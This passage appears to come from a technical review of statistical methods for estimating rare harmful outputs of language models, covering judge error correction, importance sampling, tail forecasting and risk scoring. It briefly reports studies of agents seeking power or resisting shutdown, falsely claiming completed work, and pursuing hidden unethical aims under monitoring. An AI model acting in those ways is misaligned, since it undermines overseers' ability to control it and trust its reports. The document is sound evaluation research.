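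Not knowing the judge's error rates also makes it harder to show that a system is safe enough. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold. They convert the threshold into a flagged rate with the same formula, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about s and f. Suppose the threshold is 20 harmful turns per 100,000, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a system that is exactly at the threshold. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the system would pass with up to 43 flags in 200,000 turns. If the developer instead estimated the false-positive rate from one false flag among 10,000 harmless check cases, the system would pass only with 20 or fewer flags, about as many as false positives alone would produce. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap", and they found it in every practical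 method they compared.

### Prediction-powered inference and likelihood methods

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random subset of the same turns. The evaluator measures how far the judge's flagged rate in that subset exceeds the rate the people found, and subtracts the difference from the flagged rate in the full sample. A refinement called PPI++ writes the estimate as

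p̂ = h + λ(q - q_c),

where h is the share of check cases that people label harmful, q_c is the share of check cases that the judge flags, and λ determines how much weight the judge receives. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, while 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the check set is random and the sample is large. But for rare harms, it can be no better than discarding the judge. In the invented example, random check sets of 3,000 turns would contain an average of only one harmful turn for every three sets. By Chen and colleagues' variance formula, ordinary prediction-powered inference would have a standard error of about 19 per 100,000,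 the same as using the 3,000 human labels alone, because the judge and the people disagree roughly as often as harm occurs. With the best λ, about 0.5, the standard error would fall to 14 per 100,000, which is still larger than the true rate of 11.

Software that enforces a minimum number of human labels does not solve this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a package that requires at least 15 labels, because prediction-powered inference performs poorly with very few. Fifteen may be enough for a common behaviour, but 15 random turns from this traffic would almost certainly all be harmless.

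Chen and colleagues also examine maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of p, s and f that make the observed labels most probable. In large samples it is as precise as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on s and f, so that a small check set cannot lead to implausible values. The limits come from 75% Bayesian credible intervals computed from the same check set. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model replies, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence and gives each group its own error rates reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

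The limits help only if they are roughly right. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, a mistaken limit on the false-positive rate does far more damage than an equally mistaken limit on sensitivity. It does (1 - p)/p times as much, or about 9,000 times in the invented example. With no false positives in 3,000 harmless cases, their method would allow f to be anywhere from about 4 to 69 per 100,000. If the judge has 90% sensitivity, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 17 per 100,000.

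### What the check set must have in common with the traffic

All these methods use the check set to learn about turns that nobody has labelled by hand, but they make different assumptions about how the check set relates to those turns.

| Method | What must be the same in the check set and the traffic | Can the check set have extra harmful cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Yes |
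| Prediction-powered inference | Average difference between the judge's and people's labels | Only with weights that undo the selection |
| Maximum likelihood, with or without limits | Harm rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate | Not in the versions described here |

Developers often add harmful cases to a check set because a random one would contain hardly any. Suppose the set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless turns, and the judge's only mistakes are 10 misses, so it flags 5 percentage points too few of the check cases. Unweighted prediction-powered inference would add those 5 points to the flagged rate and give 5,020 harmful turns per 100,000, about 450 times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids this error, but 100 harmless cases are far too few to estimate f usefully.

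Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation where the true rate was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the check set. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. But the simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity the same in both datasets, as that method assumes. If the added harmful cases are more blatant than those in real traffic, the sensitivity measured on the check set will be too high and the corrected rate will be too low. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of reply, such as short and long ones.

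Reusing one model's check set for another model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's uncorrected labels made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and dividing by a small s - f magnified the error. PPI++ with a separate check set for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. A developer comparing a new release with the old one therefore needs hand-labeled outputs from both.

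### Checking the flagged cases first

A much cheaper design starts with the 40 flagged turns. People read all of them and find the judge's precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. The true rate is then

p = q × precision / s,

and the false-positive rate is no longer necessary. If 20 of the 40 flags are correct, the confirmed rate is 10 per 100,000. Dividing by a sensitivity of 90% gives 11 again. If that sensitivity is right, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 6.8 to 17.2 per 100,000. Forty readings have done more to narrow the estimate than 3,000 labelled harmless turns did.

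Precision doesn't measure misses, though. In Farahat's LinkedIn data, a check of the flagged postings would have shown that the flags were highly accurate, yet the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. So people also need to read some unflagged turns. If they read a random 3,000 and find no harm, there could still be up to about 200 missed turns among the 199,960, by the rule of three, which would add 100 per 100,000 to the rate.

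Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for power-seeking, such as acquiring unnecessary access or resisting shutdown, in AI agents that administer a simulated computer system. Their judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags, which lowered the rate from 1.8% to 1.4%. The reviewers also read a sample of unflagged tasks and found no misses. The researchers assumed that there were none in any of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, and they list this assumption as a limitation. If the reviewers had read 300, for example, up to 1% of the 2,749 could still have been power-seeking, or about 27 on top of the 40 confirmed. The judge also caught all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but such runs are probably easier to recognise than spontaneous cases.

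Azarm and colleagues then applied one set of error rates to all seven models, which lowered the rate of every model with any flags by about half a percentage point. Since people had already checked each flag, counting each model's confirmed flags would have been simpler and would have avoided assuming that the judge makes false flags equally often for every model.

Evaluators can look for misses more efficiently by concentrating on suspicious turns. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the general two-stage design, in which the judge rates every case and people rate a subset. Because the evaluator sets each case's chance of selection, the estimate can correct for uneven selection:

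p̂ = (confirmed flags + sum of 1/π over the misses found) / n,

where π is the chance that the evaluator would pick that turn for reading. A miss with a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two. This estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as every unflagged turn has some chance of selection and the readers are right.

Suppose a second judge with a lower threshold marks 2,000 of the unflagged turns as suspicious. People read 1,000 of those and find one miss, which represents two. They also read 2,000 of the remaining 197,960 and find none. The estimate is 20 confirmed flags plus 2 misses, or 11 per 100,000 turns. But each turn read from the remainder represents 99 turns, so one miss there would have added about 49 per 100,000. Farahat had the same problem, with some readings representing 300 postings. Concentrating on suspicious turns gives a better estimate if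 most misses are among them, but it cannot show that the other turns contain no misses.

Favoring high-risk items too heavily when sampling makes the estimate worse. Pinterest uses risk scores from other models to pick posts for its language model to label, and Dobi and colleagues report that this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. In their simulation, selecting items in proportion to their risk scores narrowed the interval by about 46%. Selecting in proportion to the fourth power of the score instead produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the narrowed one, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the result.

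The readers also make mistakes. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers caught about three percentage points more violations than a single reviewer. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently labeled 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent, without seeing the judge's verdicts. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one annotator had overlooked. False alarms are more serious in the two-stage design, where a reader who mistakes one ordinary unflagged turn for a defect could multiply the estimate several times. Several people should therefore read every apparent miss.

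### When the judge flags nothing

The food-ordering agent also had an automated check that passed or failed each conversation. In one batch, it passed all 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot account for these defects, because when q is zero the formula gives -f/(s - f), which is zero or negative for any judge that is better than chance.

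The main cause was that the check ignored the judge's notes, not that the judge failed to notice problems. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check passed all 220 because its verdict depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Sensitivity is therefore a property of the whole process that produces the reported number, and a test of the judge alone would have missed this fault.

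Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reported rate of zero places no limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is correct when the sensitivity could be zero. It could be zero here because none of the 23 defects triggered the check, which gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of 0 to 14%. But if human labels have already shown that a judge catches 90% of harmful turns like those in the traffic, no flags in 200,000 turns would put the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 3/(0.9 × 200,000), or 1.7 per 100,000. If the judge caught 20%, the limit would be 7.5 per 100,000.

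## Estimating rates too small to observe by ordinary sampling

A developer who samples 200,000 turns and finds no harmful ones can conclude that the rate is probably below 1.5 per 100,000. The sample would probably look the same whether the true rate were one in a million or one in a billion. Several methods are designed to estimate such rates from far fewer samples than counting would need. Each depends on an assumption about events the evaluator has not seen, and checking that assumption would usually require the large sample that the method is meant to avoid.

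### How many samples counting needs

For n independent turns with a true rate p, dividing the standard error of the observed rate by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is close to

1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of events, the relative precision depends on how many events the evaluator sees. The 40 flags in the invented example give a relative error of 16%. To reach a relative error of r, the evaluator needs about 1/(r²p) samples.

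| True rate | Samples for 30% relative error (11 events) | Samples for 10% relative error (100 events) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per 100,000 | 56,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 1.1 million | 10 million |
| 1 per million | 11 million | 100 million |
| 1 per billion | 11 billion | 100 billion |

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that measuring a rate of 1 per 100,000 requires around a million samples, which would contain about ten events. Nearly all of the others would be ordinary replies that reveal little about the harm. Simulated deployments, in which a developer replays past conversations through a new model, lose resolution at low rates for the same reason.

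### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Let p(x) be the probability that the model replies harmfully to input x. The event rate is the average of p(x) over all the inputs that users send. A rate of one in a million could mean that every input carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one input in a million always gets a harmful reply and the rest never do.

Harm spread evenly across inputs and harm concentrated in a few inputs need different tests. If every input carries the same small risk, an evaluator can estimate it by sampling many replies to any one of them. If one input in a million causes all the harm, an evaluator who samples a million replies to each of 1,000 random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous input.

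Real models seem to lie in between. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to get around safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be almost useless for predicting how often the model will reply harmfully when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

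### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from a different source, called the proposal, in which harm is common. It then gives each harmful reply a weight that corrects for how much more often the proposal produces it. Let P(y) be the probability that the target model gives reply y, Q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it, and h(y) 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. From k replies drawn from the proposal, the estimate is

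p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(y_i) × P(y_i)/Q(y_i).

The estimate is unbiased because Q cancels. The expected value of one term is the sum over all replies of Q(y) × h(y) × P(y)/Q(y), which equals the sum of P(y)h(y), the rate the evaluator wants. This requires only that the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target model can produce. The method suits language models well because they assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate P and Q for a whole reply.

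Suppose a model has only two possible harmful replies, A and B, to some input, and their combined probability is 10 in a million. The table compares two proposals.

| Reply | Target model | Good proposal | Weight | Bad proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply A | 9 in a million | 45% | 0.00002 | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| Harmful reply B | 1 in a million | 5% | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.000002 |
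| Harmless replies | The rest | 50% | Not counted | 49.99% | Not counted |

With the good proposal, about half of 500 replies are harmful and each has a weight of 0.00002, so the estimate is close to the true 10 in a million. Its relative error is 4.5%. Getting the same relative error by counting would take 50 million replies.

The bad proposal produces harm just as often, but it rarely produces A, which accounts for most of the true rate. In 95% of runs, the 500 replies include no example of A, and the estimate is about 1 in a million, a tenth of the true rate. In most of the other runs, A appears once with its weight of 0.09, and the estimate is about 181 in a million. The estimate is still unbiased, but that only means its average over many runs is correct. Worse, a run that misses A gives no sign that its estimate is too low. Its harmful replies all have the same weight, so its calculated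 error bar is narrow.

Importance sampling assumes that the proposal covers all the important ways in which the target model causes harm. An evaluator who has never seen the target model misbehave can't test this assumption, because they have no examples of its harmful behavior to compare with the proposal.

Long replies make extreme weights more likely, because the weight of a reply is the product of the weights of its tokens. If a proposal makes each token of a 200-token reply just 5% more likely, it makes the whole reply about 17,000 times more likely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, identify this build-up as a central difficulty for language models. They monitor it with the effective sample size,

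(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each sample. It equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. However, it uses only the weights of replies that the proposal produced, so it would raise no alarm in the runs that missed A.

Importance sampling also does not correct a judge's false flags. The good proposal above produces harmless replies half as often as the target model does, so a wrongly flagged reply would have a weight of about 2. One such mistake in 500 replies would add 400 per 100,000 to an estimate that should be 1 per 100,000. Averaged over many runs, false flags add exactly the judge's false-positive rate, as they would in ordinary sampling. If the judge wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000, the estimate means little until someone reads the flagged replies.

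### How well importance sampling has worked

Wu and Hilton (2025) introduced the problem in this form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, building on earlier work on image classifiers. They studied rare inputs instead of rare replies. They fed random strings of tokens to three very small language models and measured how often a particular token was ranked most likely to come next. To get the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions and picked 256 tokens with rates between 1 per billion and 1 per 100,000. They then tested how well each method estimated those rates with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the events even once.

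They compared two importance-sampling methods, which search for inputs that make the token more likely, with two methods that never need to find an example. The better of the second two splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than the splitting method, which was better than a constant guess, used as a stand-in for ordinary sampling.

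Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that need no examples, because some rare inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking output. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating outputs as random. These methods assume that parts of the model's activations are independent, but two parts can be uncorrelated in ordinary samples and still move together in the rare cases that produce the event.

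They acknowledge that their tests were also far from real harms, since a developer could filter out a single forbidden token. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies judged for harm. Their proposals were versions of the target model with altered internal activations, which made harmful replies more common. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they blended the target model's own token probabilities into the proposal and let the unaltered model write the later part of each reply. Tokens from the unaltered model have a weight of 1, so they don't change the reply's overall weight. They then chose the combination of settings with the lowest estimated error on a tenth of the requests.

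The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate harm probabilities near 10 per 100,000, where 500 ordinary replies would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested on 20 innocuous questions, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

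The reference estimates in this comparison are imprecise at low rates. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 10,000 replies contains one harmful reply on average, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for one event runs from 0.25 to 56 per 100,000. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests that had no harmful replies among the 10,000 sampled. Some of their estimates are far below any rate they could check, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The accuracy of such estimates depends entirely on whether the proposal covered the right replies.

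Yang and colleagues studied rarer events, with probabilities down to about 1 per billion, and chose ones whose true probabilities they could establish independently. Their proposal is a copy of the model, trained to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs does not need examples of harmful replies to build the proposal, but it does need a smooth score that indicates whether the copy is getting closer to producing the event.

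For events with rates between 1 per 10 million and 1 per billion, defined by the presence of particular tokens, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training it required. Its errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 powers of ten for events rarer than 1 per 10 million. At that error, the estimate for an event with a true rate of 1 per 100 million could fall anywhere from about 0.06 to 16 per 100 million. This is a big improvement on 128 ordinary samples, which would almost certainly contain no events, but it is too imprecise to show whether a new release is twice as dangerous as the old one.

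The way researchers score these estimates matters too, because many methods return zero when they fail. Wu and Hilton use a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

p/p̂ - ln(p/p̂) - 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4. This suits safety work, where underestimates are usually more dangerous. But an estimate of zero has no defined score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known answers. A developer estimating the rate of a new event can't do this, because they have no known answers to fit. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. This choice changed which method scored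 best in their tests. Their own method often did best when the two errors were penalized equally, and methods that tend to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more.

### Extrapolating from a less safe version

Developers often have a version of a model with less safety training, in which the harmful behaviour is common. Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, measures how quickly harm becomes rarer between that version and the real model. At every token, it blends the two models' logits (the raw scores that determine token probabilities), using a setting α that runs from 0 for the less safe version to 1 for the real model. The evaluator measures the harm rate at several blends where harm is common enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1 to estimate the real model's rate.

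For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, each step of 0.2 divides it by ten. Extending the line to the real model gives 0.01%, or 10 per 100,000. The evaluator could reach that figure without seeing the real model misbehave. Most of the replies are needed for the blend at 0.8, where measuring a rate of 0.1% with a relative error of 30% takes about 11,000. Measuring a rate of 0.01% by counting, with the same relative error, would take about 110,000.

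A test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, used harmful requests that the model had refused in all of 100 replies. The task was to identify which of these requests would draw at least one harmful answer in 100,000 replies. Logit path extrapolation reached the same AUROC as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and it also beat importance sampling. But the importance sampling in this comparison used the less safe version as its proposal without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found to reduce error. AUROC also measures only how well a method ranks the requests, so the test provides little evidence that the estimated rates are right.

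The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last blend with any observed harm, and that the less safe version misbehaves in the same ways as the real model. Suppose the real model makes one kind of false claim 10 times per million replies and another kind once per million, and removing the safety training makes only the second kind common. Almost all the false claims observed in the blends would then be of the second kind. Extending the line would give the correct rate for that kind, 1 per million, but the evaluator would report it as the total rate, which is actually 11 per million.

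### Forecasting the riskiest of many queries

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across inputs. They give each test query an elicitation probability, the p(x) defined above, and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values among many more queries. The highest values matter more than the average because a few risky queries often account for most of the danger.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. It has four steps:

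1. Estimate the elicitation probability p_i of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ_i = -ln(-ln p_i), which spreads out very small probabilities and rises as p_i rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of test queries that score at least ψ. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, the level that about one query in n exceeds. This gives ψ(n) = -(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of exp(-exp(-ψ(n))).

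Because the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies -ln p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest has 1 in 10,000. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 then changes the exponent of p, in powers of ten, from -6 to -4, so the factor is two-thirds.

| Queries | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest query |
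|---|---|---|
| 100 | -6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | -4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | -2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | -1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | -1.19 | 6.5% |

From this line, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of n queries gets a single reply:

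1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)...(1 - p_n).

They forecast the aggregate risk by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random, using the observed distribution for ordinary queries and the fitted line for rarer ones. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous by itself.

They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses its upper end. The bell curve depends mostly on typical queries, whereas the tail fit uses only the riskiest ones. The table gives the average error of the misuse forecasts, in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

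| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A minority of very bad forecasts must have raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, because 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The tail fit was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Overestimating is better than underestimating here, but it means the method is biased upwards.

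Most of these tests used an easily computed substitute for harm, the probability that the model would produce one specific text. Angell and colleagues point out that importance sampling could estimate the probability of any harmful reply instead. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. The average error for worst-query risk was only a factor of 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude). The forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would exceed a probability of 50% in 75% of cases.

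The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and the forecasts covered 10,000 to 90,000 queries for worst-query risk and up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. Jones and colleagues describe this as a range of up to three powers of ten, but a forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six. They expect the line to continue that far but did not test this. In a related experiment, their overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further.

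The main assumption is that queries outside the test set belong to the same tail as the ten riskiest queries in it. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual kind of request that always draws a harmful reply. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one. If it includes none, the ten highest scores come from other kinds of query, and the line fitted through them contains no information about this kind. The method also assumes that real users send the same mix of queries as the test set. Attackers who learn from their failures change that mix, and Jones and colleagues did not study such changes.

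### Breaking a rare event into common steps

Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the failure rates of structures, expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. Let F be the rare event, and let F_1, F_2 and so on be a series of milder events, each of which contains the next. Then

P(F) = P(F_1) × P(F_2 given F_1) × ... × P(F given the last milder event).

Four factors of about 10% each multiply to a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator can estimate each factor from a moderate number of samples.

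*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models with a tool called RARETRAP. One of the rare events they study is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. They start with 1,000 random prompts and find the minimum length of the longest tenth of the replies. They then make small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those replies, keeping a change only if the new reply is still at least that long, until they again have 1,000 samples. They repeat this until enough replies reach the target length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, this took four steps.

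| Step | Reply length (tokens) | Share of that step's samples reaching it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

The run needed 3,700 replies. If the samples within each step were independent, the relative error would be about 17%, and ordinary sampling would need around 100,000 replies for the same precision. But successive prompts resemble each other, so the real error is larger.

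The estimate of 33.5 per 100,000 is for artificial prompts and is not the rate at which Claude's users receive such replies. RARETRAP builds these prompts by using a small second model to convert random numbers into strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues state that their results are reference measures and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. Changing the second model changed some results by a factor of more than 50. For example, the estimated probability of extremely repetitive replies from Qwen3.8-27B was 5% with one second model and 0.09% with another. The method can still compare two models on the same artificial prompts.

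In four settings where the event was common enough to count, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the Clopper-Pearson interval from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

For rarer events, the method assumes that milder events lead to the severe one. This is plausible for length and repetition, because a reply has to pass 10,000 tokens to reach 20,000. Many harms have no such scale. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data, where the obvious measure is whether it did so. Even with a scale, the most severe cases may come from prompts unlike any that produce moderately severe ones. If so, small changes to the prompts that produce moderately severe cases would never lead to the most severe ones. Yang and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they tested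 a different method that also moves through the possible replies in small steps. That method found no examples of events with verified rates below about 1 per 100,000.

Liu and colleagues use a related idea for rare replies to a single prompt. Their method starts many replies and pauses them at intervals. It copies the unfinished replies that look more likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts each reply's weight (the share of probability it represents) so that the total stays the same. For example, if 2 of 100 unfinished replies look likely to turn harmful, they have a combined weight of 2%. The method might replace them with 50 copies weighted at 0.04% each. If 5 of those copies end in harm and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

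All the text comes from the original model, so the method doesn't need a separate proposal model or harmful examples to train one. The estimate is unbiased whatever rule the evaluator uses to decide which replies look dangerous, but a poor rule makes it unreliable. If harmful replies look ordinary until their last sentence, the method copies the wrong replies and usually gives an estimate of zero, which the evaluator can't distinguish from the result for a safe model.

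### Lower bounds with a guarantee

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt, rather than estimating the probability itself. The possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and the model assigns an exact probability to each branch. The algorithm searches the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. When it finds one that is already harmful, it adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring it. The counted branches do not overlap, so the total can never exceed the true probability of harm, though it may be far below it if the search misses harmful branches.

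With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the method found a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million on the probability of harm for one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harm, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 4.9%. Together, the two results place the probability between 0.06 and 4,900 per 100,000, so the upper limit is about 80,000 times the lower one. For a prompt to Phi-4, the highest lower bound was 3 in 100 trillion. The bounds changed greatly with the model's temperature setting, so each applies only to the settings used in the calculation.

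The guarantee covers harm as judged by a "safety oracle", which in several experiments was a short list of forbidden terms. If the oracle wrongly labels harmless text as harmful, the true probability of harm could be below the bound. The proof also requires that a reply, once harmful, stays harmful whatever comes next. This would not hold for a false claim that the model corrects in its next sentence.

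If the oracle is right, the bound needs no assumptions about unseen replies. It can prove that a model produces a harmful reply with at least a certain probability, but not that the model is safe, because the search doesn't show how likely harmful replies are in the branches it left unexplored.

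## Ranking individual cases by risk

Per-case risk scores can help a reviewer choose which turns to read, or an operator decide whether to stop an agent, only if harmful cases tend to score higher than harmless ones.

### Building a risk model

To predict false claims about completed work, a developer starts with past turns whose outcomes are known. People should label the outcomes if possible, because a model trained on a judge's flags will reproduce the judge's mistakes. The developer then chooses predictors, which are facts about a turn that will be available when someone has to act on the risk score. If the score determines whether the user sees the reply, the predictors could include whether a tool call failed and whether the task had many steps.

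Logistic regression is probably the simplest suitable model. It gives the risk as

p = 1 / (1 + e^-(α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ...)),

where the x values are the predictors, the β values are their weights and the intercept α sets the baseline. Software finds the α and β values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Suppose α is -10, a failed tool call has a weight of 2.5 and a long task has a weight of 1.

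| Turn | Sum in the exponent | Predicted risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warning sign | -10 | 4.5 |
| Long task | -9 | 12 |
| Failed tool call | -7.5 | 55 |
| Both | -6.5 | 150 |

A failed tool call multiplies the risk by about 12, but 99.85% of turns with both warning signs are still harmless.

A score can also come from a second language model that reads the agent's actions, from a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations), or from the agent itself. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked agents built on 15 models to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better than older models' did. Confidence ratings from newer models also generally separated successes from failures better on a customer-service benchmark, but not on GAIA, a test of general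 assistance, where some of the newest models did worse. The study measured task failure, so these results provide little evidence about how well agents would predict their own harmful behaviour.

### Leakage

A model can appear accurate because one of its predictors already reveals the outcome. For example, if a model for predicting false claims uses the user's next message, a reply such as "you didn't actually do it" will be a strong predictor, but it arrives too late to be useful. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines data leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between predictors and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. It compiles reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers.

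*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misconduct, cuts each record before the first openly unethical step to prevent the obvious kind of leakage. It has 1,000 artificial records of 5 to 10 steps, in pairs that share a task but differ in whether the agent has a hidden unethical aim. It also replaces phrases that gave the aim away, such as "frame as". Monitors generally did better when they saw more of the steps left after the cut, so earlier warnings tend to be somewhat less accurate.

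The benchmark's main measure is F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

People had an average F1 of 0.907 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.815. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 0.667 in every subject area, which is no better than a monitor that flagged every record. Because half of the records are unethical, that monitor would have a precision of 50%, a sensitivity of 100% and an F1 of 0.667.

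### Why the number of harmful cases limits the model

The invented example has 200,000 turns, but people confirmed only 20 of the 40 flagged turns as harmful. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that when events are rare, the variance of the fitted weights shrinks in proportion to the number of events, not the number of cases. The developer already knows what harmless turns look like, so another 200,000 of them would hardly improve the model.

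For the same reason, the developer can discard most of the harmless turns. Keeping a random 1% would leave about 2,000, or 100 for each harmful turn. By Wang's formulas, this would increase the variance of the weights by about 1% if the predictors have weak effects. Harm would then be about 100 times as common in the data as in the traffic, so the developer would have to add ln(0.01), or -4.6, to the intercept. Without this correction, the ranking would stay the same but the predicted risks would be nearly 100 times too high. Copying the harmful turns instead of discarding harmless ones adds no information and can make the weights less precise.

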